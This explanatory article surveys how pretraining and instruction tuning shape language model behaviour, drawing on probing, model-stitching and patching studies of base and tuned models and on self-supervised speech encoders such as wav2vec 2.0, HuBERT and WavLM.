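# Why instruction tuning is needed after pretraining, and how curated data shapes model behaviour

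## What does pretraining teach a model, and what does it leave out?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict how passages continue, using a very large body of text, most of it from the web. Post-training then turns the resulting base model into an assistant that answers questions and carries out requests. An important part of post-training is instruction tuning, in which the model trains on a curated dataset of instructions paired with desired responses. The people who write, generate or select those pairs influence what the assistant does well and how it behaves. Models that take in or produce speech mostly go through the same two phases.

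### Predicting the next token

Before a network can process text, a program splits it into tokens, which are common words and fragments of words. For example, "jumps" may become "jump" and "s". Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) gives an example with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and, for simplicity, one token per word. Given "The quick brown fox", the network outputs a probability for each of the 32,000 tokens that could come next, and these probabilities add up to 1. The training text supplies the right answer, "jumps", so nobody has to label anything. Training adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to give "jumps" a higher probability. It then does the same for "over", given "The quick brown fox jumps", and so on through the corpus.

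The quantity that training reduces is the loss. For a text with tokens a₁, a₂, …, aₙ it is

loss = −[log p(a₁) + log p(a₂ | a₁) + … + log p(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)]

where p(a₂ | a₁) means the probability of the second token given the first. A network that spread its probability evenly would give every token 1/32,000. The natural logarithm of that is −10.37, so the nine words of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" would cost about 93. A network that gave each correct word a probability of one half would pay about 6.

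A model has to learn a great deal to lower this number over billions of varied pages. To put a high probability on "Berlin" after "The capital of Germany is", its weights have to encode a fact. Other sentences require grammar, arithmetic or the conventions of a legal notice. According to *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026), models acquire the vast majority of their knowledge during pretraining. Pretraining also takes most of the computing time.

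A trained model generates text one token at a time, adding each to the text before predicting the next. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the predicted probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often sampling picks unlikely tokens.

The average pretraining loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs in the training text, regardless of whether those continuations are useful to a reader.

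### What the training text contains

A base model's behaviour depends on what kind of text usually follows a given passage on the web. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned corpus of 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, into 24 formats. A large language model labelled a sample of pages, and a small classifier trained on those labels labelled the rest. Personal blogs make up 22.9% of the corpus, product pages 11.5%, news articles 9.0% and comment sections 8.3%. Question-and-answer forums account for only 0.8%, and FAQ pages for 0.4%.

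Forums make up only 0.8% of the corpus, but that is still about 1.6 billion tokens. *MFAQ* (2021), which presents a multilingual dataset, reports collecting 155 million question-and-answer pairs from 24 million web pages. A base model has therefore seen many questions followed by answers, but it has seen far more text of other kinds, including most of the material a good answer would draw on. Wettig and colleagues, for example, count recipes among tutorials, which make up 3.6% of their corpus. A recipe page typically has a title, a personal story and a list of ingredients, but no request for the recipe.

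Newer filters favour explanatory pages. *FLUX* (2026) describes a corpus in which knowledge articles and tutorials each make up more than 14%. That gives a model more explanatory text to learn from, though an encyclopedia article doesn't begin with a request either.

### A request is also text to continue

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", which a base model may continue with "Give me a recipe for cake" rather than a recipe. This is a good prediction, because the prompt could easily come from a list of similar sentences, such as sample search queries or exercises in a language course.

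Suppose, for illustration, that 100 documents in the corpus contain the tiramisu line, and that 60 of them continue with another request, 25 with a remark by another forum user and 15 with a recipe. The loss is lowest when the model gives these continuations probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. Sampling would yield a recipe about one time in seven. Greedy decoding would do worse, because the 0.15 is spread over many possible openings ("Ingredients", "Tiramisu is made by", "You will need"), none of which is close to being the most likely. Once a second request appears, the text looks even more like a list, so a third becomes even more likely.

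OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a post-trained version of the company's base model GPT-3. In one example, the prompt was a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 continued with four more requests, for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT explained that people went to the moon and took pictures. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios (*An AI to follow instructions*, 2022) that GPT-3 guesses at a pattern as if the prompt were "text on a random webpage". The paper behind InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), likewise says that predicting the next token on a webpage is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

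### Changing the continuation with in-context examples

A base model continues whatever document it gets, so a user can supply one in which the helpful answer is the likely continuation. Patel suggests writing the opening words of an essay for the model to continue, instead of asking it to write one. A user can also label the speakers in a transcript. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) gives base models a transcript with the labels "User" and "Assistant" and no instructions, and the models write whatever comes after the last label. A base model can write either side of a conversation, so to simulate people, the paper ends the transcript with "User" and the model writes the human's next message.

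The most common method is to put in-context examples, a few questions with good answers, in the prompt before the new question, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) took three such examples from a published prompt called URIAL and tested which parts made them effective. GPT-4 scored the replies of two base models from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of varied user requests.

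| What stood in the prompt before the new question | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Three questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Three answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Three questions, each with the answer to a different one | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Three questions with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |

The second row surprised Zhao and colleagues, but it is roughly what we would expect from the tiramisu case. Three bare questions in a row make the prompt look like a list of questions, which usually continues with another question.

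In the first row, both models score above 6 without a single example. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to two decoding settings: a temperature of zero (greedy decoding) and a penalty on repeated tokens. The penalty presumably also makes a second "Give me a recipe for" less likely. At higher temperatures, the base model's score falls, while the instruction-tuned version's score hardly moves. So a base model can often answer under favourable conditions, but it is not reliable.

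Examples in the prompt don't fully make up for that. In most of the model families that Zhao and colleagues compared, the official tuned version beat the base model with URIAL, and the gap was widest when the user asked a follow-up question. With URIAL, the base version of GPT-4 scored 7.96 on first questions and 5.04 on follow-ups. The released GPT-4 scored 8.96 and 9.03. The gap was probably wider on follow-ups partly because URIAL's three examples were all single exchanges.

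### How speech enters a model

A recording is a long series of air pressure measurements, commonly 16,000 per second, which is far too many for a language model to treat each one as a token. Engineers shorten it in one of two ways. The first uses an audio encoder, a network usually pretrained separately on speech, to condense each second into at most a few dozen lists of numbers, called features. A small adapter then converts the features into the form in which the language model receives text. The second matches each short stretch of sound to the nearest entry in a fixed inventory of a few hundred or a few thousand sounds. Engineers can add these entries, called discrete speech tokens, to the text vocabulary. The model can then predict the next speech token as it predicts the next word, which also lets it produce speech, but the matching discards some detail of the voice.

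A speech language model takes speech as input, produces it as output, or both. Many start from an existing text model, called the backbone model. When the tiramisu request is spoken, it is also ambiguous in a new way, because the model could sensibly respond with a transcript of the words, a translation of them or a recipe.

### Terms for what comes after pretraining

Post-training is all the training after pretraining that turns a base model into a usable assistant. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented family of models, describes three stages: supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning (training on comparisons of better and worse responses) and reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given target outputs, using the same kind of loss as pretraining but a much smaller and better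 dataset. Instruction tuning is SFT on instructions and responses.

Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (Shi, 2025) lists LoRA among the methods that need less. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added low-rank weights. For example, alongside a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, it might add two thin tables with 65,536 weights in total, about 0.4% as many as the original.

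A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states, without changing the model, to test what information can be read from those states. Researchers might find, for example, that a base model's states distinguish requests from statements even where the model responds to both in the same way.

### Two ways to measure instruction following

The first measure is the head-to-head win rate. Two models respond to the same requests, a third model judges which response is better, and the win rate is the share of comparisons a model wins. Equally good models would each win 50%. AlpacaEval, the test that most of the studies here use, also corrects for length because judges tend to favour longer responses. A win rate depends on the opponent and the judge, so win rates from different studies are rarely directly comparable.

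Patel and colleagues used the measure to test whether adding requests to web text would make up for their shortage. Their software matched web documents with about 18 million templates made from real users' queries, then produced questions that each document could answer, with at least 80% of each answer copied from the document. A model with 1.8 billion parameters (weights) that did all its pretraining on these pairs won 63.6% of comparisons against a model of the same size pretrained on the original documents, and 73.6% when the experiment was repeated with a second, smaller corpus. The form of the text therefore matters even when the content comes from the same pages. But the losing models had received no instruction tuning, so the experiment doesn't show whether this method beats the usual sequence of pretraining and then tuning.

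The second measure, IFEval, was published by Google researchers in 2023 and doesn't use judges. It consists of about 500 prompts with constraints that a short program can check, such as writing at least 400 words, using no commas, or answering entirely in lower case. The score is the share of constraints, or of whole prompts, that the responses satisfy. Scoring is objective and takes little effort, but it is narrow, because a bad recipe passes as long as it meets the constraints.

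### The gap

Hewitt and colleagues compared two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B-Feb2024, with instruction-tuned versions of the same models. They chose OLMo because its developers had not deliberately included instruction data in pretraining. Including such data was becoming common, and it blurs the line between a base model and a tuned one. The Llama base model won 2.4% of comparisons with its tuned version, and the OLMo base model won 4.7%.

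They then gave the same models an easier test, which was to assign a higher probability to the right response to an instruction than to a good response to another, randomly chosen instruction. The base Llama did so for 80.4% of pairs and the tuned Llama for 77.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. By this test, the base models matched responses to instructions as well as the tuned ones did. Both responses can still be far less likely than a continuation such as "Give me a recipe for cake", which is why the ability seldom shows in what a base model writes.

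*The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives evidence that base models contain something like the assistant character before anyone trains for it. Its experiments took a direction in the internal states of two tuned models that corresponds to this character, and shifted the internal states of the matching base models along it. The base models then described themselves more as helpful kinds of people.

Why does a pretrained model that represents so much do so little when someone asks? And if a small amount of further training can change that, how does the choice of examples affect the model's behaviour? By OpenAI's account, the training that produced InstructGPT used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, yet people preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

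## What do text models represent that their answers do not use?

A model can answer badly because its internal states lack the information the answer needs, or because it has the information but fails in the readout, the process that turns what it represents into an answer. The difference matters for instruction tuning because a few examples might repair a readout, but a model that lacks the information has to acquire it. The base models that ranked right responses as well as their tuned versions did, but rarely wrote them, seem to have a poor readout.

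Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, describe an extreme case. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small post-trained model, whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. It answered "YES" for all 1,200 conclusions, though half did not follow. But a probe trained on the model's internal states scored a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time, even for logical structures absent from the probe's training data.

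Most of this information had reached the model's own output. "YES" led "NO" by more for valid conclusions than for invalid ones 89% of the time, but it led in every case. Subtracting one constant from the lead raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 82%, mostly through the same shift. When the model lacks the information, both the probe and the output probabilities score close to chance. On a task that required tracking an ant over a long series of moves on a grid, the probe scored 58% and the output probabilities 54%, where guessing gives 50%.

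### What a successful probe shows

Each layer of a language model computes an internal state, a list of numbers, for every token in the prompt. That state can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones. The model generates its answer from the last token's state after the final layer. Researchers usually train a probe on the states from one layer.

If a probe can predict a property from a layer's activations, such as whether a statement is true, that property is readable at that layer, but the probe may have learned much of the mapping itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang tested for this by giving every word a random label, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising words. Some probes still do well, and *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites one with 97.5% accuracy on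 the real task and 91.9% on the random one. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) adds that probes can extract a good deal of information even from random features, so a probe's score means little without a baseline.

A model can also represent information that doesn't affect its answer. In the synthetic tests in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes read properties with high accuracy even when the task did not require them. A failed probe is weak evidence that a property is absent. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that such a failure shows only that a linear classifier can't read the property at that point in the network.

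### Exchanging parts of two models

To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change something inside it and see whether the answer changes. A base model and its post-trained version are convenient for this because tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the layers of one usually still work with those of the other.

Model stitching joins the lower layers of either the base or the tuned model to the upper layers of the other. For example, a researcher might run a prompt through layers 1 to 8 of the base model and then layers 9 to 32 of the tuned one. If the hybrid answers as the base model does, replacing the tuned model's first eight layers is enough to undo the effect of tuning.

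Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs one version of the model, saves its states after layer 16, for example, and inserts them into the other version at chosen tokens, such as those of the question. If a base model given the tuned model's states answers as well as the tuned model, the improvement was already present at those tokens by layer 16. The researcher still can't tell which earlier computation produced it.

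### Recognising AI-written text

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) applied probes, stitching and patching to base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The models had to judge whether German texts came from a human or an AI. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 passages from newspaper articles and 238 textbook summaries.

Each text's score was the log probability of "KI" (AI) as the next word minus that of "Mensch" (human). To measure how well the scores separated the two kinds of text, Laubrock used d′, a statistic from signal detection theory:

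d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

Here AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, and z converts that chance into standard deviations of a normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. A d′ of 1 means the AI text scores higher in 76% of pairs, and a negative d′ means human texts tend to score as more AI-like than AI texts. A general bias towards one answer doesn't change d′, because it shifts all the scores together. This made d′ useful here, since in most conditions the models gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

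Probes reached a median d′ of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper passages and 3.70 on the summaries. A classifier that used only word frequencies did at least as well, so the distinction was not subtle. The models' own answers were much worse, as the table shows. It gives d′ with the same plain prompt for both versions. For authorship, d′ is averaged over the three sets of texts. The last two columns are for a second task, described below.

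| Model | Authorship, base | Authorship, post-trained | Negated statements, base | Negated statements, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.09 | −0.52 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.42 | −0.02 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.16 | −0.61 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.11 | −0.20 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.09 | −0.27 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.19 | 0.13 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

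Post-training lowered d′ for authorship by an average of 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). The average drop was 0.29 when Laubrock included two other versions of the prompt. Individual results were less stable, with only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type showing a drop with all three prompts. The developers of OLMo 2 and Apertus released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after each stage of post-training, and in both models the drop on the textbook summaries came during supervised fine-tuning. OLMo 2's d′ dropped from −0.12 to −0.50 at that stage and ended at −0.44.

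Some of the post-trained models did clearly worse than guessing, including Qwen3 8B, which scored −1.01 on the newspaper passages. The misplaced threshold that Villuri and colleagues found can't explain this, because moving a threshold doesn't change the order of the texts. On the chats, most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI, although the students who wrote the human messages used more of them than the AI did. Laubrock guesses that the models had learned an outdated picture of AI prose as stiff and formal. Sixteen labelled examples in the prompt helped most models, but in all five comparisons the post-trained version still did worse than its base model.

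Post-training also changed how the models used background information. Laubrock told them either that AI had written 20% of the texts or that it had written 80%. An ideal judge's log-odds of "AI" would be higher in the 80% case by ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16, or about 2.77, for every text. The base models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40, and five of the six post-trained models by 3.67 to 10.93. These larger shifts arose partly because post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds in general.

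Other researchers can't repeat the authorship tests because the students have not been asked for consent to publish their messages, the newspaper texts are confidential, and the human-written summaries are under copyright. The newspaper passages also come from only 14 articles. These limits make the second task important, since it uses public data.

### Negated statements

The second task was to say whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true. With 748 pairs of a true and a false statement, the highest d′ the test can register is 4.54. Probes reached this maximum in all six base models and reached or came close to it in all the post-trained ones. Several base models still answered poorly, and Apertus tended to rank false statements above true ones. Post-training corrected these answers. The Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models already ranked the statements perfectly,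 and post-training made OLMo 3 slightly worse. The Gemma results are less certain because the base versions gave only 18% to 32% of their probability to the two permitted answers.

Laubrock trained a probe on plain statements ("The city of Bokaro is in India") and applied it to negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probe ranked false negated statements above true ones. It had apparently learned whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the "not". After supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of probe ranked the negated statements correctly. The base models may have based their answers on this simpler association, though Laubrock did not test this statement by statement.

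In most models, post-training did little to change the answers on affirmative statements about diverse facts. The base models' answers were already fairly close to what the probes could read, so a better readout could improve them only slightly.

### Where the change sits

For authorship, the weights that mattered were mostly in the early layers. On the textbook summaries, the Apertus base model had a d′ of 0.43 and the fine-tuned model had −0.04. A hybrid with the base model's first 8 layers and the fine-tuned model's other 24 scored 0.59, and the reverse hybrid scored −0.50. So the first eight layers determined whether the model could do the task. But both hybrids scored outside the range of the two original models, and combining layers that were not trained together can have effects of its own. In OLMo 2, the change built up over roughly the first 14 layers. For negated statements, the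 repair depended mainly on layers 9 to 16 in both models.

Patching on the same summaries showed that the change was mostly in the states for the question. At layer 16, replacing those states in the fine-tuned Apertus with the base model's raised d′ from −0.04 to 0.41, nearly the base model's own score. Replacing the states for the text being judged made almost no difference. The swap also worked in reverse, and in OLMo 2. For negated statements, patching the fine-tuned model's states into the base model at the tokens after the statement, at the same layer, completely restored performance in both base models.

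The two models differed below the middle of the network. In OLMo 2, inserting the fine-tuned model's layer 12 states for the negated statement itself into the base model transferred 82% of the repair, with no change to the base model's upper layers. In Apertus, the same exchange never transferred more than 23%. Post-training had therefore changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, not only the readout, while in Apertus most of the change was in the later tokens that draw on the statement. Laubrock found the same contrast when the statement came before the question, so the new representation in OLMo 2 did not depend on knowing the task.

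### Two thousand labelled examples

The fine-tuning data may explain why tuning helped with one judgment and harmed the other. Laubrock searched the supervised fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and Apertus by keyword and found thousands of requests to judge whether statements were true, but none to judge whether a human or an AI had written a text. This is only a correlation, and a keyword search can miss requests with unusual wording.

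A training experiment tested the idea directly by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model with LoRA. Every run used the same 20,000 ordinary conversations, and some added 1,994 authorship judgments of news texts, with either correct or random labels. The table gives the resulting d′.

| Texts judged | No judgments added | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| News similar to the training texts | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
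| Newspaper passages | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Training on correct labels made the model much better at distinguishing AI-written from human-written text in newspapers and textbooks, even when the text came from AI models that had written none of the training examples. But it made the model worse than guessing on chats. Probes could still detect the authorship of the chats about as well as before, so the model had not lost the information. It had learned to judge by features that mark AI-written news, and in chats these features indicate human authorship. A probe fitted to news in the untuned base model supports this. Its scores for individual chat messages correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, and at 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels.

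In another condition, Laubrock labelled the more formal texts "AI" whoever had written them. This raised d′ to 0.32 on the textbook summaries, where the AI texts really were more formal. The labels therefore set the direction of the readout, but its usefulness depended on the texts being judged. The experiment doesn't explain the decline that followed the released OLMo 2's official fine-tuning, because fine-tuning on the 20,000 ordinary conversations, about 2% of the original data, did not reproduce it.

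### A weaker case from syntax

In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who would leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John, even though Mary is the nearer noun. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, tested models on 48 such sentences in English, Chinese and German. They measured which answer the model preferred, what a probe could decode from its internal states, and what came out when they passed states from intermediate layers directly through the model's output layer. The last measure needs no trained classifier, so training a probe can't inflate the result.

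In all seven models in the main comparison, the probe was at least as accurate as the output layer, which was at least as accurate as the answers. Instruction tuning lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B's answers from 59.4% to 51.0% and the best probe's accuracy from 93.8% to 83.3%. In the larger Qwen3-1.7B, the answers improved from 70.8% to 77.1%, while the probe fell from 98.6% to 95.8%.

These differences are small for the size of the test. The fall in Qwen3-0.6B is 8 of 96 answers, since each sentence appeared in two formats. It shrinks to three percentage points in a version of the test that averages over the order of the options, and in another version it becomes a gain of one point. The probes also had a shortcut, because all eight German sentences of the "promised" type use the same verb, and a probe could learn that this verb goes with the first noun. When Lu and colleagues tested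 probes on verbs missing from their training data, only Qwen3-14B passed on the "promised" type. The information is clearly present in that model, yet in one format it answered only 58.3% of these sentences correctly. This result also depended on how the question was asked, since the model got at least 93.8% right when the order of the options was averaged out.

In the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, patching in states from a correctly answered sentence helped most around layers 18 to 20, close to where the probe worked best. In the tuned version, it helped most at layer 26, ten layers after the probe's best layer. Qwen3-14B, which Lu and colleagues patched only in its tuned version, showed the same lag.

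### How late a tuned model settles

Zhou (2026), in *The Convergence Gap*, found a similar delay in next-token prediction generally. The method converts the state at each layer into a probability for every possible next token, p_l, and compares it with the model's final probabilities, p_L:

convergence gap at layer l = KL(p_l ‖ p_L)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measured here in nats (units based on natural logarithms), is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. In all six pairs of models, the tuned version stayed further from its own final prediction until later in the network. In the late layers, the two versions differed by 0.43 nats when Zhou compared only predictions of similar confidence, and by 0.76 with a more refined way of reading the layers.

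Zhou then swapped feed-forward blocks, the parts of a layer that process each token's state separately, between the base and tuned models. Putting the tuned model's late blocks into the base model increased the gap by 0.34 nats, while putting in its early or middle blocks hardly changed it. Random changes of matching size to the late layers had almost no effect.

Zhou also examined how this exchange affects the text written by one model, Gemma 3 4B. When the tuned version received the base model's late blocks, an automated judge preferred the intact tuned version in 94.7% of comparisons on prompts that call for an assistant's manner. Accuracy fell only from 51.7% to 48.3% on a multiple-choice knowledge test, and rose from 85.0% to 92.5% on reasoning problems. In this model, the late blocks mattered much more for behaving like an assistant than for knowledge, but Zhou had chosen it because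 the exchange affected it most.

### Where tuning acts

Zhou's finding about late layers seems to conflict with Laubrock's about early and middle ones. A second paper by Zhou, *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026), partly reconciles them. It measures how strongly a model prefers the tuned version's next token to the base version's, in logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. Replacing the base model's late layers with tuned ones raised this preference by 0.76 logits when the earlier layers came from the base model, but by 2.44 when they were tuned as well. Much of the late layers' effect therefore depends on the states they receive from tuned earlier layers. Not all further training creates this dependence. In OpenMath2, a model tuned on mathematics, the late layers had about the same effect with either set of earlier layers.

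The evidence is more consistent about position in the prompt. By the middle of the network, the changes that Laubrock traced had reached the tokens after the text, where the prompt asks for the answer. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) reports related evidence from three models and 12 tasks. Giving a base model the fine-tuned model's stored states for the prompt could transfer the fine-tuned behaviour, and giving the fine-tuned model the base model's states could remove it. According to Laubrock, these effects came mainly through the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and the chat template (special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends).

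Tuning also appears to reuse much of the machinery that pretraining built. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts containing a false statement, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. Across three model families, the base versions went along with a one-sentence falsehood 65% to 87% of the time, and the tuned versions 22% to 37%. Yet mostly the same attention heads, the components that let one token draw on earlier ones, determined whether each version went along with it. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) examined heads that make a model abandon a right answer when the user hints at a wrong one. Copying the base model's weights for these heads into a tuned model hardly changed how often it abandoned right answers, so tuning must have changed the behaviour elsewhere, for example in what reaches the heads.

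Tuning therefore changes weights throughout the network, and many of its effects appear where the model identifies the requested task. This partly supports the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that abilities come almost entirely from pretraining. However, the results for negated statements in OLMo 2 show that tuning can also change how a model represents content. Most of this evidence comes from open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and Laubrock traced authorship through the layers of only two models. Stitching and patching require the weights of both the pretrained and tuned versions, which the developers of the most capable models do not release.

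## What do pretrained speech models represent, and what can they do with it?

A text base model produces text, as an assistant does. The pretrained speech models that researchers relied on around 2020 turned a recording into lists of numbers and couldn't produce an answer. Engineers had to train a separate output for each thing they wanted to find out from a recording.

### Predicting hidden stretches of sound

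These models are speech encoders that learn from recordings without transcripts. Training hides parts of a recording, and the encoder has to infer from the surrounding sound what belongs there.

The encoder that Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) presented in *wav2vec 2.0* produces one list of numbers for every 20 milliseconds of sound. Training hides about half of these positions, in stretches that average 0.3 seconds. At each hidden position, the encoder has to pick the true sound out of 101 candidates, and the other 100 come from other hidden positions in the same recording. The main part of the loss is

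loss = −log [exp(s₀/0.1) / (exp(s₀/0.1) + … + exp(s₁₀₀/0.1))]

where s₀ is the similarity between the encoder's state and the true sound, and s₁ to s₁₀₀ are its similarities to the distractors. An encoder that found all the candidates equally similar would have a loss of ln 101, or about 4.6. The speaker's voice is little help in this task, because all the candidates usually share it.

*HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) used labels instead of distractors. A clustering program sorts short frames of sound into 100 groups, and the encoder learns to predict the group of each hidden frame. These groups match the sounds of a language only roughly, so Hsu and colleagues clustered the trained encoder's internal states into 500 groups and trained it again to predict those.

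What a speech encoder represents depends partly on its pretraining task. *WavLM* (Chen, Wang et al., 2021) kept HuBERT's prediction task but mixed a second voice, or sometimes noise, into a fifth of the recordings. The encoder still had to predict the labels of the original speech, so it had to keep track of the main speaker. In the smallest version, the mixing lowered the error rate in working out who speaks when from 6.03% to 4.55%.

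None of these tasks involves responding to anyone. Given a spoken request for a tiramisu recipe, HuBERT could only produce 50 lists of numbers for each second of audio or predict which group a missing frame belonged to. To make it transcribe speech, Hsu and colleagues replaced the layer that predicted groups with an untrained one for predicting letters, then trained the model on transcribed recordings.

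A pretrained speech model can learn to transcribe from very little transcribed speech. With ten minutes of it (48 recordings), the best wav2vec 2.0 model got 4.8% of words wrong on clean recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. A separate text language model helped select among possible transcripts. With 960 hours of transcribed speech, the error rate was 1.8%. The encoder must have already represented most of the information needed for transcription before it was trained on any transcripts.

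### A separate head for each task

Yang, Chi and colleagues (2021), in *SUPERB*, turned this approach into a benchmark that now has 15 tasks. Researchers freeze the encoder and train a small network, called a head, for each task. The head receives a weighted sum of the encoder's layers:

h̃ₜ = α₁hₜ¹ + α₂hₜ² + … + α_L hₜᴸ

Here hₜ¹ is the first layer's state at time t, L is the number of layers, and the weights α are at least 0 and add up to 1. Training adjusts these weights along with the head, so each task gets its own mixture of layers.

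For five of the tasks, the head is a linear classifier, which makes it a probe. The table compares three encoders with a filterbank, a standard measurement of how loud a sound is at each frequency. All four are tested with the same kind of head.

| Task | Filterbank | wav2vec 2.0 Large | HuBERT Large | WavLM Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds (error rate) | 82.0% | 4.8% | 3.5% | 3.1% |
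| Keywords (accuracy) | 8.6% | 96.7% | 95.3% | 97.9% |
| Speaker's identity (accuracy) | under 0.1% | 86.1% | 90.3% | 95.5% |
| Intent of a command (accuracy) | 9.1% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| Emotion, out of four (accuracy) | 35.4% | 65.6% | 67.6% | 70.6% |

The linear heads achieve almost nothing when they are given filterbank features instead of the encoders' output. This makes it unlikely that the probes learned the tasks by themselves, as probes sometimes can.

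A pretrained speech encoder can't use what it represents to perform a task without a head. A head fixes both the question and the possible answers. The keyword head, for example, can only choose between ten words, "silence" and "unknown". To tell a user how the speaker feels, an engineer has to collect recordings with emotion labels and train another head. The user can't ask the encoder out loud either, because it would only encode the question as more sound. With a text base model, the prompt can at least influence which task the model performs.

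### Which layers serve which task

In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models*, Yang, Chang and colleagues (2024) trained heads on single layers. Lower layers worked best for removing noise and middle layers for identifying speakers. The best layers for recognising emotion, which depends heavily on prosody (pitch, rhythm, loudness and emphasis), were somewhat higher, and those for recognising speech sounds were higher still. A head that uses only the last layer can therefore be much less accurate. In the smaller wav2vec 2.0 model, such a head got 28.4% of speech sounds wrong, compared with 5.7% for one that used a weighted sum of all layers.

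Yang and colleagues found that a layer's weight α was only loosely related to how well the layer performed alone, with a rank correlation of 0.39 for speech sounds and 0.49 for speakers. Reading each layer's importance from the weights, as Chen and colleagues did for WavLM, would be easier but may therefore mislead.

In *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models*, Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022) measured how strongly each layer's states correlate with the sounds and words in a recording. In wav2vec 2.0, these correlations peak in intermediate layers and drop near the top. The model's training target is a version of its own early sound features, and its last layers become more like those features again. HuBERT and WavLM predict labels that come from intermediate layers, and they keep information about sounds and words closer to the top. For classifying spoken commands,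 the best layer was always among the three with the most word information.

Speaker information can become very hard to extract from the late layers. *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (2024) reports that linear probes identified speakers less accurately from the late layers of wav2vec 2.0 than from those of an untrained network.

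Training on transcripts changes the last layers of the network most. According to the review *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (2022), after such training the last layers of wav2vec 2.0, especially the final two, encode spelling and words instead of returning to sound features.

### Why speech is harder to predict than text

A speech language model that predicts the next speech token doesn't need a head for each task, because it can give any answer that someone could speak. But speech takes far more tokens than text. *Unlocking Speech-Text Compositional Powers* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "How are you", which is at most five text tokens but takes about a second to say and roughly 60 to 200 speech tokens.

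*MiMo-Audio* (2025), from Xiaomi, describes a tokenizer at the upper end of this range. It divides each second into 25 frames and represents each frame with eight tokens. The first token gives the closest match in a fixed inventory, and each later token corrects part of the remaining error. At 200 tokens per second, 10,000 hours of speech becomes 7.2 billion tokens. If "How are you" is typical, the words in those recordings would take at most 180 million text tokens.

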